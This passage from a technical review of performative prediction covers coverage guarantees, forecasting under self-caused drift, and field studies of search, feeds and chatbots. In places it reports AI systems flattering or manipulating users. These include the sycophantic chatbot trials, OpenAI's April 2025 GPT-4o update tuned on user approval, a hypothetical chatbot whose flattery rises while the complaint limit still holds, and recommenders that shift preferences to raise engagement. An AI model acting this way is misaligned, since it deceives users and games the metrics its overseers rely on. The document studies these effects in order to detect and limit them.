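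They measure influence in *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The sensitivity L is the most that this distance can grow per unit of change in the model. In the click example, L is 0.5, the same as with Wasserstein-1 distance.

Their transfer theorem covers a company that has come within a distance ε of the stable model. The company deploys its model, collects fresh data, and uses them to calibrate a prediction set with coverage of at least 1 − α for that model's users. The stable model's users differ from these by at most Lε in total variation distance, and no event can change in probability by more than that. Coverage at the stable model is therefore at least

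1 − α − Lε

If the news app's prediction has reached 0.75, it is 0.05 away from the stable value of 0.8. A set with 90% coverage now would have at least 87.5% coverage at that stable value.

### Two worlds that look the same

Mahrous and Di Pietro also prove that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee useful prediction sets at the stable model in every environment with that sensitivity. The proof uses a tiny number e and two imaginary environments, both with L = 1. In the upward environment, the chance of a click is e above the prediction, up to a maximum of 1 − e. In the downward environment, it is e below the prediction, down to a minimum of e.

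Retraining in the upward world raises the prediction a little each time until it reaches 1 − e, where almost everyone clicks. In the downward world, the prediction falls to e, where almost nobody clicks. The useful set is "click" in the upward world and "no click" in the downward one. But whatever model the company deploys, the click rates in the two worlds differ by at most 2e, so a limited sample isn't enough to tell them apart. With 1,000 observations and e = 0.0001, any method that must name a single outcome has at least a 27% chance of choosing wrongly in at least one of the worlds.

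More data would distinguish these two worlds, but then a smaller e gives another pair that the larger sample can't distinguish. The theorem is therefore about the worst case among all environments with a given L, and some methods can still work in some environments with strong influence. In an earlier example, 10% of users click if the app predicts less than ½, and 90% click otherwise. The sensitivity is infinite, but once the app has settled at 0.9, a sample of 1,000 users is enough to show that the set "click" has at least 85% coverage.

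The threshold of 1 also depends on the units. In the two worlds, predictions and click chances are on the same scale from 0 to 1. If engineers expressed predictions in percent but left the outcomes as they were, a sensitivity of 2 would become 0.02, even though the users had not changed. An engineer who compares L with 1 has to measure L on the scale used in the proof.

### The cost of weaker influence

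When L is below 1, the guarantee is possible but needs more data, because the feedback multiplies an error by 1/(1 − L). Suppose the engineers mistake a click chance of 0.4 + 0.5θ for 0.41 + 0.5θ. They are off by one percentage point at every prediction, but the stable click rate moves by two points, from 80% to 82%. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the same error would move it by ten points, because each round of retraining would pass 90% of the error on to the next.

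Halving a sampling error takes four times as much data, so the required sample grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Mahrous and Di Pietro call this factor the price of performativity. It is 4 for L = 0.5 and 100 for L = 0.9. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 observations give a margin of one percentage point for the current click rate. To estimate the stable rate to the same margin from data on another model, the app would need about 60,000 observations at L = 0.5 and 1.5 million at L = 0.9, even if it knew L exactly.

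Provably, no informative method can avoid this dependence on L. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex, a method that retrains, averages the later models and then calibrates on fresh data comes close to the best possible rate.

In the simulations, L ranged from 0 to 0.7, and the number of observations needed to bring the shortfall in coverage below 2 percentage points was fitted by 107/(1 − L)² + 97. This gives about 200 observations without influence (L = 0) and 525 at L = 0.5. The increase is 2.6-fold, rather than the 4-fold increase in the first term, because the other 97 observations are needed whatever the value of L. Near L = 1, the procedure maintained its coverage only by returning the set with both outcomes more and more often.

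They also used real credit records with simulated applicants who adjust their features. As the adjustments grew stronger, the coverage of prediction ranges calibrated on old data fell well below the intended 90%. Ranges calibrated after retraining kept their coverage close to 90% but became much wider. As in the experiment by Li and colleagues, no real person responded, so these results test the mathematics and not how people behave.

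Mahrous and Di Pietro advise reducing a system's influence instead of collecting more data when L is 1 or more. In their lending model, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of default multiplied by the density of applicants near the threshold. If a loan changes that chance by 20 percentage points and at most 3% of applicants fall in any score range of width 0.01, L is 0.6. The lender can lower L by making decisions depend less sharply on the score.

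A simpler option for a company may be to stop retraining, keep one model in place and calibrate on the data that model produces. Its prediction sets are then valid for that model's users however strong the influence is, as long as those users have finished responding. This follows from the first step of the transfer theorem, which covers the deployed model's own users and puts no limit on L. The impossibility result applies to a stable model that the company hasn't yet reached.

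### Why this does not contradict the results on stability

Farina and Perdomo proved that retraining can lead to a stable mixture of models however strong the system's influence is, and Hardt obtained convergence to a single model by adding a penalty. Both results hold in the two worlds above, which shows how they are consistent with the impossibility result.

Suppose the app starts at a prediction of 0.5, e is 0.0001, and each refit matches the current click rate exactly. After 1,000 rounds, the prediction has risen to 0.6 in the upward world or fallen to 0.4 in the downward one. In either world, the app's models were never off by more than 0.0001, while any fixed prediction would have been further off on average. The mixture of past models is therefore stable, but the company is still far from the single stable model, which lies close to 1 in the upward world and close to 0 in the downward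 one. This is compatible with the impossibility, which concerns data that the company would see only after many more rounds, because a stable mixture only has to do well on the data it has already produced.

A penalty changes the model that repeated refitting settles on. With Hardt's δ set to 0.1, each refit divides the click rate by 1.1, and the prediction falls to about 0.001 or less in both worlds. Almost nobody clicks at that point, so "no click" is an excellent prediction set in either world. Hardt's result applies to this new stable point, whereas the impossibility result concerns the upward world's original stable model near 1.

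Mahrous and Di Pietro discuss another apparent conflict, this time with Perdomo's 2025 result that a forecaster can always give probabilities that are right on average, however strong its influence. The two results are compatible because a forecast of 50% can be right on average, while a prediction set with 90% coverage would still have to include both outcomes. The impossibility arises from requiring the set to rule something out.

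Performative risk control worked in the credit experiment with a sensitivity bound above 1. It defines sensitivity differently and never needs to find a stable model. It has a safe starting point and may stay there. Mahrous and Di Pietro object that keeping an average loss low isn't the same as covering the true outcome. Whether this objection applies depends on the loss, since Li and colleagues give failure to cover as an example of a loss their method accepts. The more important difference is that performative risk control protects the users of each deployed model, while Mahrous and Di Pietro's method is meant to protect the users of the final stable model.

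### Forecasting damage that the system causes

All these guarantees treat the response to a model as fixed, but some systems wear down their environment a little with every action. SPIN, the forecasting method described earlier, handles only drift that past actions don't cause. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPEN, which extends forecasting to changes caused by the system, by outside events or by both.

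Their example is a robot that can do a daily task by walking, which earns a reward of 8, or by running, which earns 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's reward for both walking and running. If each day of running cuts all later rewards by 1%, a robot that always runs earns about 634 over 100 days, while one that always walks earns 800. Running still earns more than walking on any given day, so a method that attributes the wear to outside causes will recommend running every day.

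Forecasting how well walking would do is difficult if the robot has mostly run. Suppose it ran on a random 80% of days. The logs then show the reward for walking falling by about 0.8% a day, although a robot that only walked would suffer no wear. OPEN corrects for this by answering two counterfactual questions:

1. What would the new policy have earned on each past day? Importance sampling gives an estimate, as in the tests described earlier.
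2. How would that amount have changed by the next day if the robot had followed the new policy in the meantime? OPEN applies importance sampling again, giving more weight to days on which the robot happened to act as the new policy would. For the walking policy, these are the days when it walked.

The method then fits a rule that predicts each day's performance from the previous day's, and applies it repeatedly to forecast later days. Because the daily estimates are very noisy, an ordinary fit would understate the trend. OPEN therefore smooths each estimate using the previous day's before fitting the rule, a technique economists call instrumental variables.

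The rule can be useful only if the way things change stays fixed. Chandak and colleagues assume that a policy's next performance can be predicted from its current performance and the policy in use. This is plausible for a motor but less so for readers, because two groups with the same click rate may be about to change in opposite directions if one has just discovered crime stories and the other is getting tired of them. The method can use several past days instead of one, which would help if the two groups had different click histories.

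OPEN was tested on four simulated tasks: a robot, a car that loses power when driven hard, diabetes patients whose bodies change over time, and air ambulances that wear out while the number of emergencies varies. A method that ignored change became less accurate as change got faster. A method that allowed only for outside causes did better, and OPEN was usually the most accurate. OPEN did better even on the diabetes task, where the treatment caused none of the change. When change was fast, OPEN's forecasts sometimes varied widely from trial to trial.

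OPEN gives a single forecast without a margin of error, so it can't support an update guarantee. Chandak and colleagues write that using it unmodified in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". They describe an awkward choice for practitioners between OPEN, which allows for change, and older methods, which give margins of error but assume that nothing changes.

### Protecting users or protecting predictions

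A company could use OPEN to learn that its app is making readers lose patience, because the forecast reward would fall. If the reward is clicks and the app is making readers prefer sensational stories, the forecast would rise instead, and the company would see a reason to continue.

Coverage at the stable model protects only the accuracy of predictions. At the news app's stable prediction of 0.8, the set "click" is right for 80% of users, so a company that wants 90% coverage can't use it for everyone. If the app raised its prediction to 1, 90% of users would click and "click" alone would be enough. A company that wants short prediction sets therefore has an incentive to make its users more extreme, as does one that minimizes prediction error.

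The methods of Li and colleagues and of Prinster and colleagues from 2026 can protect users if the company chooses a loss that measures harm to them. In the credit experiment, the loss counts bad loans, so it mainly protects the lender. For a medical chatbot, the loss could count false claims, much as the news app's loss counts false beliefs.

Complaints are a riskier choice, because the system can change users' standards. Suppose a chatbot company limits complaints to 10% of users and starts at 5%. Each update raises the share of flattering answers by ten percentage points. Complaints rise to 8%, then fall back to 5% as users get used to the flattery. Every update stays within the limit, even with a generous margin for users' responses. After ten updates, the share of flattering answers has risen from zero to 100%, but only 5% of users complain and the guarantee has held throughout.

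A company can also limit the change itself. The inaction baseline for the news app is a click rate of 40%. If the engineers know that the sensitivity is at most 0.5, they can cap the prediction at 0.1 to keep the app from raising the rate by more than 5 percentage points. This limit holds whether or not readers are happy with the result, and it still holds under exogenous drift as long as the sensitivity stays at or below 0.5.

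## How much deployed systems change people

To set the caps and margins in the previous section, a company needs to estimate how strongly users respond. If the response is weak, the 2020 convergence theorem applies, the stable model is close to the optimal one, and a slightly wider margin is enough to protect an update guarantee. If the response is strong, the company needs smaller steps or much more data. Experiments on search engines, social media feeds and chatbots give some idea of the strength, but they measure different things. Some record what people click on while a change is on their screen, while others ask people, after weeks of exposure, what they believe or want.

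### Performative power in online search

Performative power appeared earlier in a bound on what a company can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues designed it as something an outsider could measure. For a population U and a set F of actions open to the company, it is

P = max over f in F of: average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is participant u's current data, z_f(u) is what those data would be if the company took action f, and dist is a chosen distance. P is the largest effect of any action, so the measured effect of a single action is a lower bound on P. The investigator doesn't need to know how the company's algorithm works or what it optimizes, but must choose the participants, the data and the distance. These choices can change the result, since a video platform could have great power over what its creators produce and little over how long its viewers watch.

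Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for search engines. Their question came from an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. They wrote a browser extension that, for each search, randomly showed either the original page or an altered one. Some altered pages swapped two results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. For five months, 85 people used the extension in their everyday searches, producing 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google.

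Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. On pages with a shopping box, a one-place drop combined with ads and boxes cut its clicks by 66%. Moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over clicks on the top result is at least 0.27 among these participants. The bound on the gain from steering, 4LP, is then at least 1.08 for squared error, which makes it useless here, as it was for the news app.

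The researchers recruited participants by contacting them personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the Commission reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom.

This influence is strong but momentary. The analysis assumes that the page a person sees in one search doesn't affect what they do in the next, so it can't detect a lasting change. It does show how a ranking can produce the clicks that support it. Under every arrangement, whichever result came first received the most clicks on average, so all of these rankings were close to performatively stable. A company that ranked results by clicks alone would have had little reason to change any of them.

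### Feeds and political views

Changing what people believe appears to be much harder than changing what they click on. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta altered Facebook and Instagram users' feeds by removing reshared posts, showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, or putting posts in chronological order. None of these changes detectably affected political attitudes, although the chronological feed greatly altered what people saw and reduced their use of the platforms.

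Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did find an effect. In summer 2023, they paid users of X, formerly Twitter, to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed. In this group, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who didn't.

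Most of the trials below report effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations means that a random person from the algorithmic group is more conservative than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The algorithm had no measurable effect on which party people identified with, or on *affective polarization*, the difference between how warmly they feel towards their own party and the other one.

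The other 3,759 people were already using the algorithmic feed, and turning it off for seven weeks did not clearly change their views in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the algorithm's influence persists after a user turns it off, which would also explain why the Meta studies found no effect. The inference is indirect, since they did not turn the feed on and then off again for the same people. Users who choose a chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

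*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of 9,386 Facebook, Reddit and X users, which ran for six months around the 2024 US election. One group kept the platforms' own rankings. For the others, a browser extension re-ranked feeds using one of five algorithms meant to benefit society, for example by promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news.

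On average, the new algorithms lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which would undo about two and a half years of the average rise in the United States. But only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. People whose feeds were up to 15% added news did not become better informed.

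They expect the same change would have a larger effect if a platform made it. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their browsing, and it changed only the participants' feeds. If everyone's feed changed, participants' friends would also post differently, and creators would have a reason to adapt. On the other hand, only 3,739 people answered the last survey, which took place while the new rankings were still running. The trial therefore measured the effect of continued exposure, not whether people would have stayed less polarized after returning to the old rankings.

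### When the change is stored outside the person

An effect can outlast its cause without any change in what people want. On X, users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. In their chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was then 60% higher than in those of users who had never switched. Their new views may have lasted only because the accounts they followed kept supplying similar posts. In the theory's terms, the chronological feed doesn't have a single distribution of data, because the data depend on which feed the user had before.

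A recommender can also make the effect of a temporary intervention last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a randomized experiment on a short-video platform. To get people to go to bed, the platform promoted videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the week of the campaign, and total use rose by 2.18%. Usage stayed higher for several weeks after the promotion ended. The researchers give the explanation mentioned earlier, that users' responses to the reminders revealed a taste for celebrity content that the recommender had seldom tested, and it then showed them more.

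Other effects disappear once people get used to a change. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) reports on a Microsoft application that showed a special page after an update, with about 300,000 users in each group. Page views fell significantly in the first week, but the difference was no longer significant by the end of the third. Effects can also grow over time. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), a podcast recommender designed for long-term engagement raised podcast listening by 1.7% in the eighth week, and the paper warns that early measurements can badly understate such effects. Neither result shows that people's tastes changed. The podcast listeners, for example, may have found podcasts that suited the tastes they already had.

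### Flattering chatbots over three weeks

Many chatbot experiments last a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for instance, participants described a conflict from their own lives to a flattering or a non-flattering model and exchanged eight messages with it. The effects of such a conversation could fade by the next day or build up with use.

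Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some talked every other day about personal matters with a flattering chatbot, which affirmed whatever they thought. Others had a neutral chatbot, a challenging one, or none at all. The main results compare the flattering chatbot with the neutral one:

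| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | 0.19 smaller | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

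The first two results are the closest in this experiment to a change in what people want. The first is 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and the second is 0.19 points. The shift towards the chatbot appeared early and persisted for all three weeks, as one would expect if people were reacting to its style more than gradually changing. People did feel more understood by the chatbot over time, even though it forgot each conversation. The last survey came at the end of the three weeks, so these results don't show whether people went back to preferring their friends after the chatbot was gone.

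The choice of comparison also matters. A company deciding between two versions can reasonably compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, but measuring change from the inaction baseline means comparing the flattering chatbot with the group that had no chatbot. In some cases flattery may even lead to less change. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested what novices believed before and after they used a chatbot to solve problems. The less flattering chatbot changed more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones, so the harm from the flattering one was that it left more mistakes uncorrected.

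Evidence on dependence is weaker. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a four-week randomized trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it.

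### OpenAI's flattering update

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and pick the one they wanted to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. A company that trains or tests its chatbot on users' approval can therefore end up with one that flatters them, as happened with the update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

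The update combined changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The approval process described earlier did not stop the update. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had told the hands-on testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone. A few testers felt that something was off, but the results of the evaluations and the A/B test were good, so OpenAI released the update. It later called this decision "the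 wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI then announced changes to how it approves updates. It said behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the A/B test looked good. The company would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

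An earlier, shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It proposes giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Like the longer horizons discussed above, this should help with flattery that people grow tired of, but not with flattery they come to expect.

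Neither statement reports whether users, most of whom had the new version for only a few days, wanted more agreement from ChatGPT afterwards.

### Which changes lasted

| Study | Exposure | Evidence of a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, search results | One search | None. The design assumes there is no lasting effect |
| *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, sleep reminders | One week | Higher use for weeks afterwards, probably because the recommender had learned more |
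| Gauthier and colleagues, feed of X | Seven weeks | Indirect evidence of lasting political views, possibly sustained by the accounts people followed |
| Stray and colleagues, re-ranked feeds | Up to six months | A small change while the new ranking continued |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, flattering chatbot | Three weeks | A small change while people were using the chatbot |

None of these five studies demonstrates a change in what people want that lasts after everything the system altered around them is removed. The experiment on X comes closest. The studies don't rule out such changes, since none was designed to look for them in this way.

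### Why an effect size is not a sensitivity

The evidence partly supports the view that deployed systems influence clicks strongly and attitudes weakly. Re-ranking people's feeds for up to six months changed polarization by only 0.03 standard deviations, and a routine update presumably changes a feed less than the re-ranking did. Recommenders mostly retrain on clicks and viewing, so whether retraining converges depends on the strong, immediate effect on that behavior, while a guarantee about users' beliefs depends on the weaker effect on attitudes.

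The theorems use sensitivity rather than effect size. Sensitivity is the change in the data divided by the change in the model, and published experiments seldom report the change in the model. For example, clicks dropped 19 points when the top result moved down one place. Suppose the engine ranks results by a predicted score between 0 and 1. If the top two results score 0.50 and 0.49, lowering the first by 0.02 swaps them, so the sensitivity is at least 0.19/0.02 = 9.5. If the first must fall by 0.4 before they swap, the same experiment implies a ratio of only about 0.48. Retraining in the click example is certain to converge if the sensitivity is below 1, so these two figures would lead to opposite conclusions.

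The division isn't defined for X's feed. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.05, the kind of distance Mahrous and Di Pietro use. But an algorithmic feed and a chronological one aren't two settings of the same parameter, so there is no distance between them to divide by.

A trial can also find no average effect even though individual preferences have changed. The difference between two group averages is never larger than the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups, which is never larger than the average size of the change per person. Suppose all readers rate their interest in crime stories at 5 out of 10, and an update moves half of them to 7 and half to 3. The average stays at 5, but the Wasserstein-1 distance is 2. If half the readers instead start at 3 and half at 7, and the update makes them trade places,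 the average and the whole distribution stay the same, although every reader has moved by 4 points.

Data that a company already has are usually no substitute for an experiment. The news app shows crime stories mainly to readers it expects to click, so a high click rate among them may reflect their tastes or the promotion. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) therefore argues that detecting the effect of predictions on outcomes requires deliberate intervention. Its first estimates of how much data this takes assume that the effect is the same for everyone, which would be wrong for a chatbot that harms only a vulnerable 2% of its users. *Causal Inference out of Control* (2023) tries to estimate, without intervening, how far a platform steers consumption. It models the platform and its users as a dynamical system, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether that model is right.

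### An experiment that would measure it

To estimate its sensitivity, the news app could run a trial designed for that purpose:

1. Choose several models along the path that future updates are likely to take, and record the distance between each pair.
2. Assign whole communities to each model, so that friends see the same version and can influence one another as they would after a full release.
3. Retrain nothing during the trial. Otherwise, as with the sleep reminders, the response of the recommender gets mixed up with that of the readers.
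4. Keep each model in place until readers' behaviour levels off.
5. Compare the full distributions of whatever the guarantee is about, such as clicks or false beliefs. For each pair of models, divide the distance between the distributions by the distance between the models, and take the largest ratio.
6. Return everyone to the same feed, with the accounts they followed at the start, and measure them again some weeks later.

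The fifth step estimates the sensitivity, and the sixth separates a lasting change in readers from a reaction to what is on the page. To estimate the inaction baseline as well, the company would need a group that doesn't use the app.

Such a trial needs far more readers when the models' predictions are close together. Suppose the engineers want to estimate the sensitivity to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. If two models' predictions differ by 0.5, the engineers need to measure the difference in click rates to within 5 percentage points, which takes about 770 independent readers per group. If the predictions differ by only 0.05, as they might in a cautious update, the engineers need to measure it to within half a point, which takes about 77,000 per group. Assigning communities instead of individuals would raise both numbers.

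Large differences are easier to measure but harder to test on real people. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small partly because users notice when a service gets worse. An earlier experiment on Bing in the Commission's case ended after one week for that reason.

Even a perfect trial would give only a lower bound on sensitivity, because the steepest response may lie between the models that the company tested. In an earlier example, 10% of users click when the app predicts less than ½, and 90% click otherwise. Engineers who tested predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 would calculate a sensitivity of 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, although the true value is infinite. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) has the same limitation. It estimates sensitivity only near the deployed models, and it has to establish separately the uniform bounds that its results for the stable model require.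 A company that wants to use a margin like that of Li and colleagues must therefore make an assumption about how users respond between the models it has tested. The assumption is easier to defend if those models are close together and cover the whole range the company plans to use.

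## Whether the influence can be measured in time

A trial that measures users' full response takes months, and a company may want to release its next update sooner. Yet every method that rebuilds an update guarantee needs some information about that response before the release:

| Method | What the company must know | Where that comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, margin for users' responses | An upper limit on how far losses move per unit of change in the setting | Knowledge of the field |
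| Mahrous and Di Pietro, coverage at the stable model | The sensitivity L | In lending, the effect of a loan on default and the density of applicants near the threshold |
| Prinster and colleagues, conformal methods | How likely each policy is to take each action | The company's own system, assuming that reactions to a given input never change |
| Chandak and colleagues, OPEN | That performance changes by a fixed rule, and that past policies sometimes took the new policy's actions | Logs for the rule itself, but assumption for its being fixed |
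| *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, confidence regions for the stable model | Limits on the response across the whole range of models | A separate argument, since its estimates apply only near deployed models |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity is typically unknown. They could check their own limit of 1.38 because they had programmed the applicants' reactions, which no real lender can do. A company has to estimate the sensitivity from its past updates, its logs or a trial on some of its users.

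### Strength of influence from three successive models

Hardt shows that retraining can reveal how strong the feedback is. Suppose that the average outcome is a stable part s plus β times the prediction, and that the company refits with a penalty δ. Subtracting one round of retraining from the next cancels the stable part:

fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁ = [β/(1 + δ)] (fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

Each change in the model is therefore a fixed multiple of the previous change. For a model that makes predictions about many items, the formula for the strength is

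β = (1 + δ) ⟨fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ⟩ / ‖fₜ₊₁ − fₜ‖²

The angle brackets mean the average over all items of the product of the two changes. The denominator is the average of the square of the first change.

The news app uses no penalty, and three of its successive predictions are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The increments are 0.2 and 0.1, so the strength of the influence, β, is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which is correct. The share of users who would click without the app's influence is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and retraining will end at a prediction of 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The engineers could calculate all of this after two refits. The formula for β also works when retraining diverges. For example, predictions of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.6 have increments of 0.6 and 1.8, so β is 1.8/0.6 = 3.

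These results are exact only with unlimited data. If the engineers fit each model to 1,000 users, the estimate of 0.5 has a 95% margin of about 0.2. A few rounds later, when the increments have shrunk to 0.025 and 0.0125, the margin is about 1.4, and the engineers would need about 50 times as many users to bring it back to 0.2. As retraining settles, successive models become so similar that the engineers can learn little from them about how users would respond to a different one.

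The formula also assumes that users' tastes and their responsiveness to the app stay the same. Hardt works out what happens if they don't. Let sₜ and βₜ be the stable part and the strength in round t, and let Δₜ be the increment fₜ₊₁ − fₜ. Without a penalty,

Δₜ₊₁ = βₜ₊₁Δₜ + (βₜ₊₁ − βₜ)fₜ + (sₜ₊₁ − sₜ)

The last two terms vanish only if nothing changes between rounds, or if the changes happen to cancel. Suppose the app has gone from 0.4 to 0.6, and something changes before the next refit:

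| Change before the third model | Third prediction | Estimated strength | True strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stable interest rises from 0.4 to 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Stable interest falls from 0.4 to 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Responsiveness rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Responsiveness falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If interest falls by ten points, the app seems to have no influence, and engineers who relied on the estimate would leave no margin for users' responses.

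Slow responses cause a different error. If readers move only a fifth of the remaining distance towards their eventual response each month, monthly retraining gives predictions of 0.4, 0.44 and 0.476. The ratio of the increments is 0.9. From this, the formula still gives the correct stable prediction of 0.8, but it gives the share of readers who would click without the app's influence as 8%, when the true figure is 40%.

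### What ordinary logs can show

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when a company can estimate its influence from its logs, without comparing successive models. The paper assumes that a model affects each person only through the prediction about that person, that the model changes outcomes but not who uses the system, and that the company records every prediction.

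Even then, they prove, the logs can't identify the effect if the prediction is a fixed function of the person's recorded features. Suppose x measures a reader's past interest in crime stories, the app predicts a click chance of 0.8x, and the true chance is 0.4x plus half the prediction. The true chance is then also 0.8x, so the predictions are accurate. But the logs would look the same if the chance were 0.8x regardless of the prediction. The two cases differ only when the company deploys a different model. If a new model predicted 0.2x, the click chance would be 0.5x in the first case and 0.8x in the second.

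Adding a little randomness to the predictions would separate the two rules, at least for new models whose predictions stay within the range the company has tried. Without randomness, engineers need an assumption about how features and predictions affect clicks. If they know that past interest has a linear effect on clicks, and the deployed model's predictions vary nonlinearly with past interest, then any nonlinearity in the click rate must come from the predictions. If the app moves a story to the top whenever its score passes ½, they can compare readers whose scores are just below ½ with those whose scores are just above it. These readers are almost alike, so a jump in clicks measures the effect of prominence near that threshold.

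The argument *Actions Have Consequences* makes for deliberate intervention therefore has exceptions, but each relies on an assumption instead of an intervention. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn that conclusions become more fragile the more a new model differs from the old one, and recommend using such estimates only for small updates. Randomizing isn't always possible either. They note that a lender would have to assign interest rates at random, which regulation currently prohibits.

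Measurement is also limited when only a few models have been deployed. In an experiment with credit data, *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) supposes that a lender has seen how applicants respond to a baseline model and two others that each put weight on one feature. The lender can then estimate how applicants respond to those two features, but not to the other seven. The paper proposes choosing a model that performs well under the worst response within some range of the estimated one, though someone still has to decide how wide that range should be.

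### Forecasting preferences under a new recommender

A guarantee about preferences needs a forecast of something that no log contains. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to make one before a recommender's release. It has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on logs of what each user was shown and what they chose. For each moment, the network estimates the user's current preferences. An assumed *choice model*, a formula for how people with given preferences pick from a list, turns that estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones.
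2. Simulate the new recommender. It proposes a list, the network predicts the user's choice, and both become part of the simulated history for the next round. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of users' preferences.
3. Compare the forecast with changes that the designers consider safe. One standard is the user's initial preferences. The other is how preferences would develop under a recommender that picks at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender.
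4. Add the comparison to the training objective, so that the recommender loses reward when it causes other shifts.

One measure of how far a preference shift is from a safe one uses the items that the user chose under the new recommender. The distance is the total value the user places on those items when choosing them, minus the value the same user would have placed on them under the safe preferences. It is large if the user enjoys the items only because the system has changed their preferences.

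They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. These users made more predictable choices when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. The table gives the total value of the chosen items under three sets of preferences, for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
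|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but users would have given its items a slightly negative value under their original preferences. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30% and removed most of the unwanted shift. A penalized recommender trained only against the learned network, without contact with the users, did almost as well when the researchers tested it on those users.

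The network correctly ranked the penalized recommender ahead of the unpenalized one, but it underestimated the unpenalized one's effects. It estimated that recommender's distance from users' initial preferences at 4.3, when the true distance was 7.6, and its distance from the random-recommender standard at 3.5, when the true distance was 8.6. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two recommenders, but an update guarantee needs an upper limit on the shift. An estimate of half the true value could make an unsafe update look safe, as happened when the news app set its margin at half the true sensitivity.

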